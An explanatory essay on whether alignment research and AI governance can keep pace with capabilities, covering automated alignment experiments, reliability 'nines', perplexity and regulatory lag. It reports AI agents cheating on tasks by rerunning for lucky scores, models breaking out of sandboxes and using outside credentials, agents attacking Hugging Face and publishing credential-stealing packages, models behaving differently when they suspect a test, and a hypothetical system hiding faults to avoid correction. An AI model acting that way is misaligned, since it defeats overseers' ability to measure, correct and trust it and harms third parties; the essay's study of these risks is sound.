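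*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested AI agents on research that has no single score to improve. Kirgis and colleagues gave the agents ample resources and the main questions from two papers that were not yet public, then had the papers' authors judge the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues chose this method over submitting AI-written papers to conferences because peer review is erratic and an acceptance doesn't show how many similar papers reviewers rejected first. Two questions are too few for a reliable success rate, but the result fits the researchers' view that choosing well is harder than carrying out the work.

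Agents did much better in the largest of these tests on alignment itself. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten kinds of bad behavior in small models, including deception, flattery and helping with harmful requests. Five agents worked on each problem at the same time and shared their results. For up to 48 hours, they read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried each one for about half an hour on one processor.

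The researchers made it hard to succeed by cheating. Each method had to improve the model on several tests at once without making it noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The agents never saw the test questions, and one test was completely hidden from them. The top method improved the score on the hidden test for all ten problems. The chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

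For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing an idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven problems that people had worked on, after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents did no better when they started from a human idea. The comparison favors the agents, though, because only the agents could learn from each attempt. Their winning method was also the best of about 150, so some of its advantage was probably luck.

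A smaller experiment came closer to the plan of having each generation of AI align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had received only part of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 approaches and raised the model's alignment score to 65%. The released model, which Anthropic's staff had aligned, scored 72%. Sonnet's best approach needed only about 2,400 training examples. But the score covered only the same ten problems, and nobody tested whether the improvement would last after much more training on other tasks.

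The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most cases they reran the same thing to try for a luckier score, as the models in Epoch AI's experiment had. None of the methods that the researchers reported as successes came from cheating. The researchers warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that other agents might.

In these experiments, agents failed to match people at inventing a training method, which is capabilities research, but succeeded at correcting known faults, which is alignment research. The results therefore don't show that agents are always better at capabilities research. The alignment agents could try a new idea every half hour, and people chose their tests. If much of alignment is work like this, p could be high. But if the hardest part is discovering dangers that no test exists for, agents that do well on known faults may barely raise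 p.

Chen and colleagues expect alignment research to slow down as it moves to harder faults, some of which may appear only after an agent has worked for days. The commenter on the January forecast expected the same difficulty for capabilities. Both fields may need longer experiments, and it isn't clear which will slow down more. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a group that tests AI models, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure, which adds to the uncertainty.

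### How a deficit could become permanent

If AI takes over both kinds of research while alignment is behind, alignment might never catch up. Lermen's simple model of self-improving AI assumes that capability, C, grows at a rate proportional to itself:

dC/dt = kC

This gives exponential growth, as long as shortages of data, hardware or new ideas don't slow it down. The model can be extended to alignment by letting A be the highest level of capability that developers can handle safely. Suppose they can trust only AI at or below that level to do alignment research. Alignment then grows in proportion to A:

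dA/dt = jA

If j equals k, the ratio of A to C never changes. Suppose C is 10 and A is 8 when AI takes over the research. When C reaches 100, A will be only 80, so the shortfall will have grown from 2 to 20. Even if j is 10% higher than k, alignment doesn't catch up until C has grown more than ninefold. But if A had started at 12, equal growth would have kept alignment ahead. So a modest lead or deficit at the start could matter more than a great deal of later research.

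The result depends heavily on whether people can get trustworthy alignment research from AI that they don't trust. If they can, the most capable AI can work on alignment too, and A grows at a rate of jC. If j equals k, A stays 2 behind C as C rises to 100, so the shortfall becomes relatively small. If alignment advances only 0.41 times as fast as capabilities, as in the first example, A reaches only 45. Carlsmith's option of using untrusted AI for work that people can check thoroughly could therefore keep alignment from lagging capabilities by a fixed proportion, but it wouldn't make up for a large difference in speed.

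In Lermen's worst case, nobody can correct the deficit. Developers who find a fault in a model today can return to an earlier version, retrain it or stop using it. A misaligned system far more capable than people might hide the fault and prevent any of these responses. Before that point, developers could still hold capabilities back to give alignment research time to catch up.

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) makes a related objection, calling fully automated alignment research a contradiction in terms because building the AI that takes over would be the last alignment work people did. Any mistake they made in that system could affect everything it did afterward. Keeping people involved reduces this danger but leaves work that agents can't speed up. The paper also notes that even people enthusiastic about automated alignment don't feel ready for AI to improve itself today.

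### Preparing alignment research for automation

If AI is likely to speed up capabilities research more than alignment research, that is also a reason to start automating alignment research now. The January forecast draws this conclusion and recommends building the necessary software, writing detailed research proposals and publishing failed experiments for AI to learn from. Companies could also use each new model for safety research for a month before using it to improve capabilities, or promise a fixed share of their computing power to safety research.

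The formula suggests concentrating on the work that agents can't yet do. In the first example, making the agents 100 times as fast as people instead of ten times would raise the speed-up in alignment research only from 2.2 times to 2.5 times. Letting them do 80% of the work instead of 60% would raise it to 3.6 times. Alignment would then be about 1.5 years late instead of 3.6 years late, assuming capabilities research didn't speed up any further.

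Good tests are one way to let agents do more of the research. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers received $150. At that price, money may be a smaller obstacle than the lack of tests that represent the dangers people care about. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the tests, agents search for methods that improve the scores, and people then refine the most promising methods. They also propose training AI to predict faults before they appear, and to turn a few examples of a new fault into a realistic test.

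Some of this work would also help capabilities research, since software that runs alignment experiments can run other experiments. If the same tools let agents do 95% of capabilities research instead of 90%, the relative speed of alignment would still rise from 0.41 to 0.52, and alignment would be 1.9 years late instead of 3.6. But dangerous AI would arrive about five months earlier, so governance, which was already seven years late, would be even later.

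## Measuring whether alignment is catching up

The speeds in these examples are invented. To tell whether alignment is catching up with capabilities, researchers would need to know how fast each field is moving and how far each still has to go. The three-date example gave both distances in years. Researchers can't do that in reality, because nobody knows how capable an AI would have to be to cause an irreversible catastrophe, or what its developers would have to show before they could call it aligned.

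Capabilities researchers do at least have scales that show steady movement. Alignment researchers have a scattered set of failure rates.

### Capability on a single scale

To calculate the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to models' results on each benchmark. In simplified form, a model's expected score is

1/(1 + e^(−s(m − d)))

where m is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty and s is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Epoch AI estimates all of these together, so a hard benchmark can distinguish two models that both get nearly everything right on an easy one.

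Epoch AI set the index's scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between models' scores are meaningful. When the index launched, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling in the length of tasks that a model could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person.

Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering, the top score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this feature. Ivanov gives a more recent version of the trend, 16.6 points a year, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. On November 9, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief* that this is above the earlier trend but is only one data point. The top score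 has risen 24 points in the 15 months since GPT-5 in August 2025, or about 19 a year. If five points still corresponded to a doubling of task length, task length would double about every four months at 14 points a year and about every three months at 19.

The index is less exact than these figures suggest. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* but 169 in the November newsletter. At 14 points a year, the difference equals about two and a half months of progress. Lee also found that Astra led in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, which probably matters more for automating AI research. Developers can train models to do well on particular benchmarks. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found signs of acceleration in three of four measures of capability but could not settle on a precise growth rate.

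Still, a model that scores 174 is clearly more capable than one that scores 150, but alignment has no comparable scale.

### Showing that something won't happen

A capabilities researcher can show that a model can prove a theorem by having it prove one, but an alignment researcher has to show that a model won't do something terrible, even in situations nobody has tried. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, describes the alignment researcher's problem as finding evidence of absence. A 99.9% success rate would be excellent in most of AI, but in alignment the remaining 0.1% could include a catastrophic failure.

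Showing that a model rarely fails takes many tests. If a model fails at a rate f, the chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is about e^(−fn). To keep that chance to 5% or less, n must be at least 3/f. A thousand tests without a failure therefore support only the claim that the model fails less than 0.3% of the time, which could still mean almost 3,000 failures a day if it does a million tasks a day. To show that the rate is below one in a million, a developer would need three million tests without a failure. Aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Navaie mentions this as an analogy rather than a target, because alignment researchers lack the accident records and well-defined ways of failing that make such a figure meaningful.

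The calculation also assumes that the tests are a random sample of the situations the model will face. But the system that matters most will be stronger than any that researchers have tested, and it may behave differently when it detects a test. Running more tests of the same kind doesn't fix either problem.

One possible unit is the "nine of reliability", which Hendrycks and Mazeika discuss. If a system succeeds with probability p, its number of nines is

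k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

A system that succeeds 90% of the time has one nine of reliability, and one that succeeds 99.99% of the time has four. Each additional nine is a tenfold drop in failures, so counting nines still shows progress when the failure rate is already low.

### What the misbehavior rates show

Two sets of results from late 2026 can be expressed in this unit. Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep a model from reaching anything outside it, and counted how often each model used outside credentials or files (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). The security startup Gray Swan measured how often AI agents cheated on tasks in 25 scenarios and published the results in December in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026).

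| Test | Model | Failure rate | Nines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, leaving the sandbox | Claude Mythos 5 | 39% | 0.41 |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 1.48 |
| | Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 1.51 |
| Gray Swan, cheating on tasks | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 2.10 |
| | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 1.39 |
| | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 1.10 |
| | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 0.29 |
| | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 0.20 |

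Anthropic's models clearly became much less likely to leave this sandbox, but the measured speed of improvement depends on which model you start from. The gain from Mythos 5 in June to Mythos 5.2 in November is equivalent to 2.6 nines a year, while the gain from Opus 5.5 in September to Mythos 5.2 is equivalent to only about 0.2. The smaller gain could be chance, since Anthropic would need about 120,000 independent scenarios per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 3.3% and 3.1% at the usual 5% significance level.

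Gray Swan's results compare models at about the same time, so they don't measure the rate of progress. But they do show that capability doesn't determine how much a model cheats. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have roughly equal scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but Fable cheated five times as often. This suggests that developers' choices make a large difference. It is less clear how much of that difference comes from alignment research that would also work on a dangerous system, since companies also have commercial reasons to stop their models from cheating.

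Both tests cover known kinds of misbehavior. A developer that finds a fault can train its next model to avoid it, which lowers the failure rate but gives no evidence about faults nobody has looked for.

Even known faults are hard to measure when a model suspects it is being tested. Mythos 5.2 said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behavior in real use harder to predict. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in a UK government test, an early version of the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

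Suppose a model never left the sandbox when it suspected a test, and otherwise left in 39% of scenarios, the same rate as Mythos 5. If it suspected a test 92% of the time, researchers would measure a failure rate of 3.1%. That would look like more than one nine of improvement over Mythos 5, even though the model was no safer in use. Nothing shows that this happened with Mythos 5.2, and a model that considers the possibility of a test doesn't necessarily change its behavior. But the failure rate alone can't rule it out, and the problem gets worse as models get better at recognizing tests.

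### Safety scores that rise with capability

A safety score can also improve because the model became more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika warned in 2022 that ordinary progress in capabilities could be mistaken for progress in safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which they co-wrote, checked how often this was true of existing benchmarks. The study collected the scores of dozens of language models on standard capability tests and combined them into the single weighted average that best accounted for the differences between models. It then calculated how closely scores on each safety benchmark followed that average.

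Scores on many safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability. More capable models did better on a popular test of truthfulness, for example, largely because they knew more. The scoring method could matter a great deal. One common measure of calibration, which also depends on how often a model is right, improved with capability. Another, which measures only the gap between confidence and accuracy, hardly improved. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models were more dangerous.

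"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" defines safetywashing as presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. A model that becomes more truthful because it is more capable is still more truthful. But if a benchmark score rises whenever capability does, it would keep rising even if alignment research stopped, so it can't show whether alignment is catching up. A low correlation with capability isn't enough to make a benchmark a good measure of safety either, because the benchmark can also be unrelated to anything dangerous.

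These correlations describe the models of 2024 and may have changed. More recently, researchers have examined whether safety results are reliable. In a small pilot, Navaie reviewed ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, but only four reported worst-case or adversarial results. One person classified all the papers, and ten are too few for a precise estimate. Still, if outside checks are this uncommon across the field, it will be hard to measure how fast alignment research is progressing.

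Researchers could reduce the problem by comparing models of equal capability. If a 2027 model with an index score of 174 cheated less than Fable 5.2 does, a higher score couldn't explain its greater safety. This comparison would come closer to measuring the rate of alignment progress, provided that newer models weren't also better at detecting tests.

### The dispute over perplexity

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed another yardstick for capability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that later methods mainly harness it. He therefore wants developers to compare how well their models predict text. If a model gives probability pᵢ to the word fragment that actually comes next at each of N points, its loss is

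L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

and its perplexity is e^L. A model that always gave the correct fragment a probability of one-half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options.

OpenAI measures its models' loss on internal code that it keeps out of the training data. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems once it had fallen to about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). With natural logarithms, these losses correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1.

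Perplexity has some advantages over a collection of benchmarks. It doesn't run out of difficult questions, and developers can measure it before training a model to be a useful assistant. A METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) thought perplexity was a much better basis for limits than computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

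But perplexity measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Those two models are 27 points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so perplexity alone would miss much of the progress made in that period.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It misses much of what makes models capable, and developers could easily manipulate it. A limit on loss would also push them toward more reinforcement learning, which rewards models for successful outputs and which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. The Rupture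 Brief gives an example from his figures. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a capability index that Anthropic uses. At 14 points a year, that 15.5-point gap represents more than a year of progress.

Kaplan also notes that each company measures loss on its own code, so the figures aren't comparable between companies. Loss depends, too, on how a model splits text into fragments. Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve might be an artifact of how the company measured it.

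Ivanov estimated how much capabilities progress perplexity misses by studying 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights. He fitted a linear regression to predict each model's index score from its perplexity and release date. Among models with the same perplexity, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best downloadable models overall. About half of the progress therefore happened without any improvement in perplexity. If the same is true of the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of capabilities progress. Ivanov doubts that the estimate would apply directly to them, especially if a cap made every company concentrate on methods that don't lower perplexity. The result hardly changed when he measured perplexity on web text instead of code, which answers one objection to OpenAI's choice of data.

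Laws based on the scale of pretraining have the same weakness. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that such laws were taking shape just as companies turned to reasoning methods for further gains.

There is also no known perplexity level at which models become dangerous. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart. Even with a perfect measure of capability, we would still need to measure the rate of alignment progress to tell whether alignment is catching up. Under Pachocki's proposal, a company would stop at an agreed limit until its ability to monitor AI behavior reached a certain milestone, so someone would have to decide how to measure that ability too.

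### Risk removed per month of research

Capability points and nines of reliability can't be compared directly. Between June and November, Anthropic's top public model gained about 12 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and its restricted counterpart gained 1.1 nines on the sandbox test. Nobody knows how many nines a model needs at each level of capability, so we can't tell from these gains whether alignment was catching up.

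Alignment and capabilities research could both be measured by their effect on the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a month of capabilities research raises that risk by two percentage points and a month of alignment research lowers it by one and a half. Risk then rises by half a point a month, so alignment is falling behind even if every safety score is improving. If capabilities research slowed by half while alignment research continued at the same pace, risk would fall by half a point a month.

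The closest existing measurements are of speed on particular tests. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 raised another model's alignment score to 65% in about 60 hours. To estimate how much risk this removed, we would need to know how likely the ten faults in the test were to cause a catastrophe and how much the new training reduced that likelihood. No AI has yet caused such a catastrophe, so there are no past cases to estimate either from.

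Nobody has measured how much risk a month of safety research removes, so anyone who models the value of delay has to assume a figure. Developers could get somewhat closer to measuring it by training hidden goals into some models and asking safety teams to find them, without saying which models have them. If the teams missed 40% of the goals one year and 20% the next, in equally capable models, their methods would have halved the share that escaped detection. Repeating the exercise with stronger models would show whether detection was keeping up with capability. But a planted goal may be easier to find than one that develops by itself, and developers would still have to multiply the share missed by the chance that a real model has such a goal and could act on it.

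## Governance lag: how long rules and institutions take

Governance lag is the delay between a risk appearing and working rules being in place to deal with it. This delay is easier to study than how long alignment will take, because governments record the dates of nearly everything they do. It has up to six stages: people notice the risk, they agree that it matters, a legislature or agency passes rules, somebody builds a body to apply them, that body enforces them, and, if the risk crosses borders, governments reach agreement with one another.

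### Where the time goes

After a dramatic accident, people can notice a risk and agree that it matters within days, but with a slow or disputed harm this may take decades. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that institutions get more warning when AI takes off slowly. The warning helps most with dangers that nearly everyone would want to prevent if they saw them coming, such as pandemics, and less with subtler ones, such as the corruption of human values.

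Agreement can also stall even while experts are watching the problem. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes an argument that fleets overfish when nobody knows how many fish it is safe to catch, because political pressure favors the optimistic estimate. Governments that want economic growth from AI have a similar reason to prefer reassuring estimates of its risks.

Passing rules takes a minimum amount of time because the law requires some of the steps. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, explains that a US agency issuing binding rules has to give notice, take public comments and justify each change. These steps slow the agency down, but they let companies plan for the rules and make it harder for the best-informed companies to shape the rules in private.

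A new regulatory body has to hire staff, choose tests and approve outside assessors. Khan calls this a "multi-year build" for the most capable AI, partly because researchers haven't agreed on how to measure loss of control or how far AI is improving itself. More money can speed up hiring, but the regulator can't test for loss of control until researchers develop a test. Developing that test is alignment research, so faster alignment research could shorten this part of the lag.

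Enforcement can't start until a company breaks a rule and somebody finds out. An international agreement can't proceed until the slowest government it depends on is ready.

Suppose it takes one year to notice a problem, two to agree about it, one to pass rules, two to build the body, one to enforce the rules and two to reach international agreement. That adds up to nine years, the figure in the three-date example. Halving the time it takes to pass rules would save only six months. Starting to build the body while legislators were still debating could save a year, but somebody would have to pay staff who might never be given any powers.

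### Collingridge's dilemma and the pacing problem

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why governments often act late. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. In his words, quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the harms are obvious, businesses and habits have grown up around the technology, making it hard to change.

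Legal scholars call the gap between the speed of technology and the speed of law the "pacing problem". It leaves some technologies under outdated rules and others without any. Marchant (2011) argued in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* that technology was accelerating while legal oversight was, if anything, slowing down. Legislatures deadlock, agencies have to produce more and more analysis to defend their rules, and courts are slow. When an appeals court ruled in 2001 on Microsoft's conduct toward its competitors, it noted that the events were six years old, which it considered an eternity in computing.

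A faster government would fully solve the pacing problem but only partly solve Collingridge's dilemma, although Technology Liberation Front calls the dilemma a restatement of the pacing problem. A parliament that could pass a law in an afternoon still wouldn't know what to put in it while the technology was new, but it could wait longer for evidence.

Collingridge proposed ways to manage his dilemma, though Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, find that people cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his work. His remedies included keeping several technical options open and choosing systems that tolerate mistakes and are easy to correct. For AI, this might mean keeping older models available, so that a government could order a dangerous model withdrawn without shutting down every business that relied on it.

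Experience since 1980 has been better than the dilemma suggests. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, pollution rules usually lagged behind the industries they covered and then caught up. Millions of polluting cars were on the road before anyone started cleaning them up. But catching up late counts as success only if the damage in the meantime isn't sudden or irreversible, and the arrival date is defined by an irreversible catastrophe.

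Aviation and nuclear power are more encouraging precedents, because their worst accidents are also sudden. Fairly few organizations run these systems, and they are competent and can build in several layers of protection. Newly discovered risks and technologies with broad, poorly defined uses have been harder to control. AI resembles both groups in some ways. Khan counts roughly five leading developers, so a regulator would have few organizations to supervise. But misalignment is a new kind of risk, and the same model can write poetry, design drugs or attack a computer network.

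### Europe: more than six years

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and EU lawmakers adopted it in June 2024. Many of its obligations concern "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. These obligations were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but lawmakers have postponed them. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products. Even without another delay, the earliest of these obligations will apply more than six and a half years after the proposal.

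Lawmakers spent the first three of those years passing the Act, but the building stage caused the postponement. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, lawmakers wanted companies to have the technical standards and other support needed for compliance first.

Even the postponement, an urgent law that mainly gave companies more time, took 250 days from proposal to taking effect. HaystackID's *Council Clears the AI Act Rewrite as the Enforcement Clock Keeps Ticking* (2026) reports that the Commission proposed it on November 19, 2025, Parliament approved it on June 16, 2026, by 423 votes to 57, and the Council, which represents national governments, followed on June 29. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that it took effect on July 27, six days before the old deadline. The Council says negotiators gave the new dates "utmost priority", but one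 case doesn't establish the minimum time such a law takes.

The original proposal for the EU AI Act covered AI systems with a specific purpose. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, before the Act passed, lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models but kept a definition of "serious incident" designed for the older kind of system. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) examines the effect of that definition in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

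The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. "Property" appears to mean physical objects, so on a literal reading OpenAI didn't have to report the attack, though it did. It didn't report an incident in May, when its agents flooded a software registry with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. The Commission's guidelines say that serious cybersecurity breaches count, but the guidelines aren't binding.

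### California: fast because it asked for less

California lawmakers introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to prepare safety plans and be able to shut the models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which requires developers to publish their safety procedures and report critical incidents. It took effect on January 1, 2026.

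California took just under two years to get from the first bill to a law in force, including a veto. SB 53 could move quickly because disclosure needs little new infrastructure. Khan considers transparency the easiest part of AI regulation to set up, since companies already publish safety frameworks and reports that lawmakers can use as templates. A law requiring safety tests would have had to wait until someone developed them.

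SB 53 soon had the same problem as the AI Act. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the theft of a model or a loss of control over it must be reported only if it causes death or injury. Another category of incident requires at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The law will often not cover an AI agent that escapes its test environment and attacks another company, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. An executive order has since directed state officials to recommend amendments, including a new definition, so part of the process has to start again.

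### Cyber incidents: a definition still unsettled after four years

An older US law on incident reporting shows how long a single definition can take. President Joe Biden signed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act on March 15, 2022. Organizations that run essential services, such as power companies and hospitals, would have to report serious cyberattacks within 72 hours. Congress left the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to decide which organizations and attacks the law would cover.

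According to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), CISA had two years to propose a rule and another 18 months to finish it. Even on schedule, reporting would have started about three and a half years after Congress acted. CISA published its proposal in April 2024 but missed the October 2025 deadline for the final version. Companies objected that the proposed definition would cover too many of them and flood the agency with reports of minor incidents.

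CISA then planned more public meetings for the spring of 2026, but a lapse in the department's funding delayed them. In July, Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026) reported the new target. The rule instead went to the White House for review on October 1. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that it was still there on November 10 and that only civilian federal agencies had to report incidents to CISA. The draft isn't public. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* lists the scope of reportable incidents among the points that companies may still want to contest.

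Congress left the definition to CISA, so the argument over it took place inside the agency instead. Khan expects similar trouble with the phrase "critical safety incident" in AI proposals. Cyberattacks were easier to define than AI incidents, because security experts had been classifying them for decades.

### Lag times pace

AI keeps improving while governments work. The amount by which it outgrows a rule before the rule takes effect is

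capability gap = lag × pace

The top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising by about 14 points a year since late 2024. At that rate, if a rule takes three years to come into force, the best models will score 42 points higher by then than when work on the rule began. If AI progress doubles in speed and the rule still takes three years, the increase will be 84 points. To keep it at 42, governments would have to finish the rule in a year and a half.

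The table shows how far AI would advance if a new rule took as long as each of these cases.

| Case | Period | Years | Gap at 14 points a year | Gap at 28 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postponing Europe's high-risk rules | Proposal to entry into force | 0.68 | 10 | 19 |
| California | First bill to SB 53 in force | 1.90 | 27 | 53 |
| US cyber-incident reporting | Signing to November 10, 2026, still unfinished | 4.66 | 65 | 130 |
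| Europe's AI Act | Proposal to rules for stand-alone high-risk systems | 6.62 | 93 | 185 |

These periods leave out the time it took to notice each problem and agree to act, so the full lags were longer. The laws also had different aims. California's lag was short, but its law required disclosure, and no government in the four cases gained a tested ability to stop a dangerous model.

The same multiplication gives how early a warning has to come. With a three-year lag and 14 points of progress a year, people have to recognize the danger in a model 42 points below the one that could cause the catastrophe. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, is 44 points below Claude Fable 5.2, so a government that wanted rules ready for Fable 5.2 would have had to foresee its dangers by studying something like Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If progress had been twice as fast, it would have had to foresee them in a model 84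 points below Fable 5.2.

Lawmakers can try to write rules for models that don't exist yet, but their success then depends on how well they predict the pace of AI progress. If they plan for three years of progress at 14 points a year and AI advances at 28, the rules will still be 42 points behind.

A numerical threshold can also go out of date. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If algorithms keep getting three times as efficient each year, as MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated, then in three years a developer could use about one twenty-seventh of the computation to build a model as capable as one trained at the threshold today, and the law wouldn't cover it. The Institute for Law & AI therefore recommends that the duty to report apply to all of a leading developer's general-purpose models, whatever their size.

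### Amodei's proposal

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei worried that early government actions on AI were "at least a year out of step" with its progress. A year of progress at the recent pace is about 14 index points. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which would have to follow the rules he proposes and which plans to spend substantial sums promoting them.

Amodei thinks the first two stages caused the delay. In 2023 and 2024, AI looked to most policymakers like another consumer app, and even those who were worried didn't know what form the dangers would take. Anthropic therefore supported laws such as SB 53 that would help governments anticipate them. He thinks the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview has now made the danger undeniable and that disclosure is no longer enough.

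He wants governments to treat the most capable models roughly as the US Federal Aviation Administration treats airplanes. His proposal has five main parts:

- Qualified outsiders test every model above a computing threshold for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.
- The government can block a release, or reverse it, if the risks are unacceptable.
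- Either a public agency or private organizations under government inspection carry out the tests.
- Developers protect their models from theft and let experts try to break in.
- Developers promptly report safety incidents in the four areas.

The power to block would cover only those four risks and come with protections against political favoritism. A plan that OpenAI published eight days earlier would also require tests before release, but would not let the evaluator block a model. Khan notes that under OpenAI's plan a developer could release its model if the government missed the testing deadline, so a slow agency would have little effect.

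Amodei's proposal is stronger, but it depends on many of the same things that don't exist yet, including accepted tests for loss of control and automated research. If developing these tests takes several years, the proposal may come too late by his own estimate. He thinks AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" is likely if current trends continue for another year or two.

OpenAI's plan would replace state laws with a federal system, and the order in which those changes take effect also matters. Congress could cancel the state laws immediately, but Khan warns that the federal tests wouldn't be ready for years. In the meantime, companies would face fewer rules than before Congress acted.

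Amodei accepts that much stricter rules may become necessary, perhaps soon, if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than airplanes. But he doesn't want to "get ahead of ourselves", and would design rules for the dangers emerging today while preparing to respond faster to new ones. If rules designed for the models of June 2026 took two years to put in place, they would apply to models 28 points stronger, a larger difference than the one between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2. His approach would therefore depend heavily on the preparation for faster responses.

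### When slow rules are better

Governments can imprison people and close businesses, so Amodei thinks it is usually good that they don't act hastily. An early rule can also address the wrong danger. Drawing on Anthropic's experience with its voluntary safety policy, he writes that when a company fixes a list of requirements for future models, those that turn out to matter little can easily take up 95% of the effort, while some of the largest risks aren't on the list. Laws are much harder to revise than a company's policy.

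A mistake in a law can last for decades. In 1958, Congress banned any food additive that caused cancer in animals. Scientists soon found evidence that at least half of all chemicals might cause cancer in animals at very high doses, but Marchant notes that Congress didn't fix the law until 1996. Europe may have avoided a similar mistake by being slow. If it had adopted the AI Act within a year of the proposal, the law would have contained no rules for general-purpose models, and lawmakers would have had to reopen it after ChatGPT came out.

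Waiting helps only if somebody learns something in the meantime. The best argument for early transparency laws is therefore that they give regulators evidence, even if they don't make any model safer. Narrow definitions of an incident do a lot of harm because they can exempt companies from reporting the escapes and break-ins that come before a catastrophe, which keeps regulators from learning from them.

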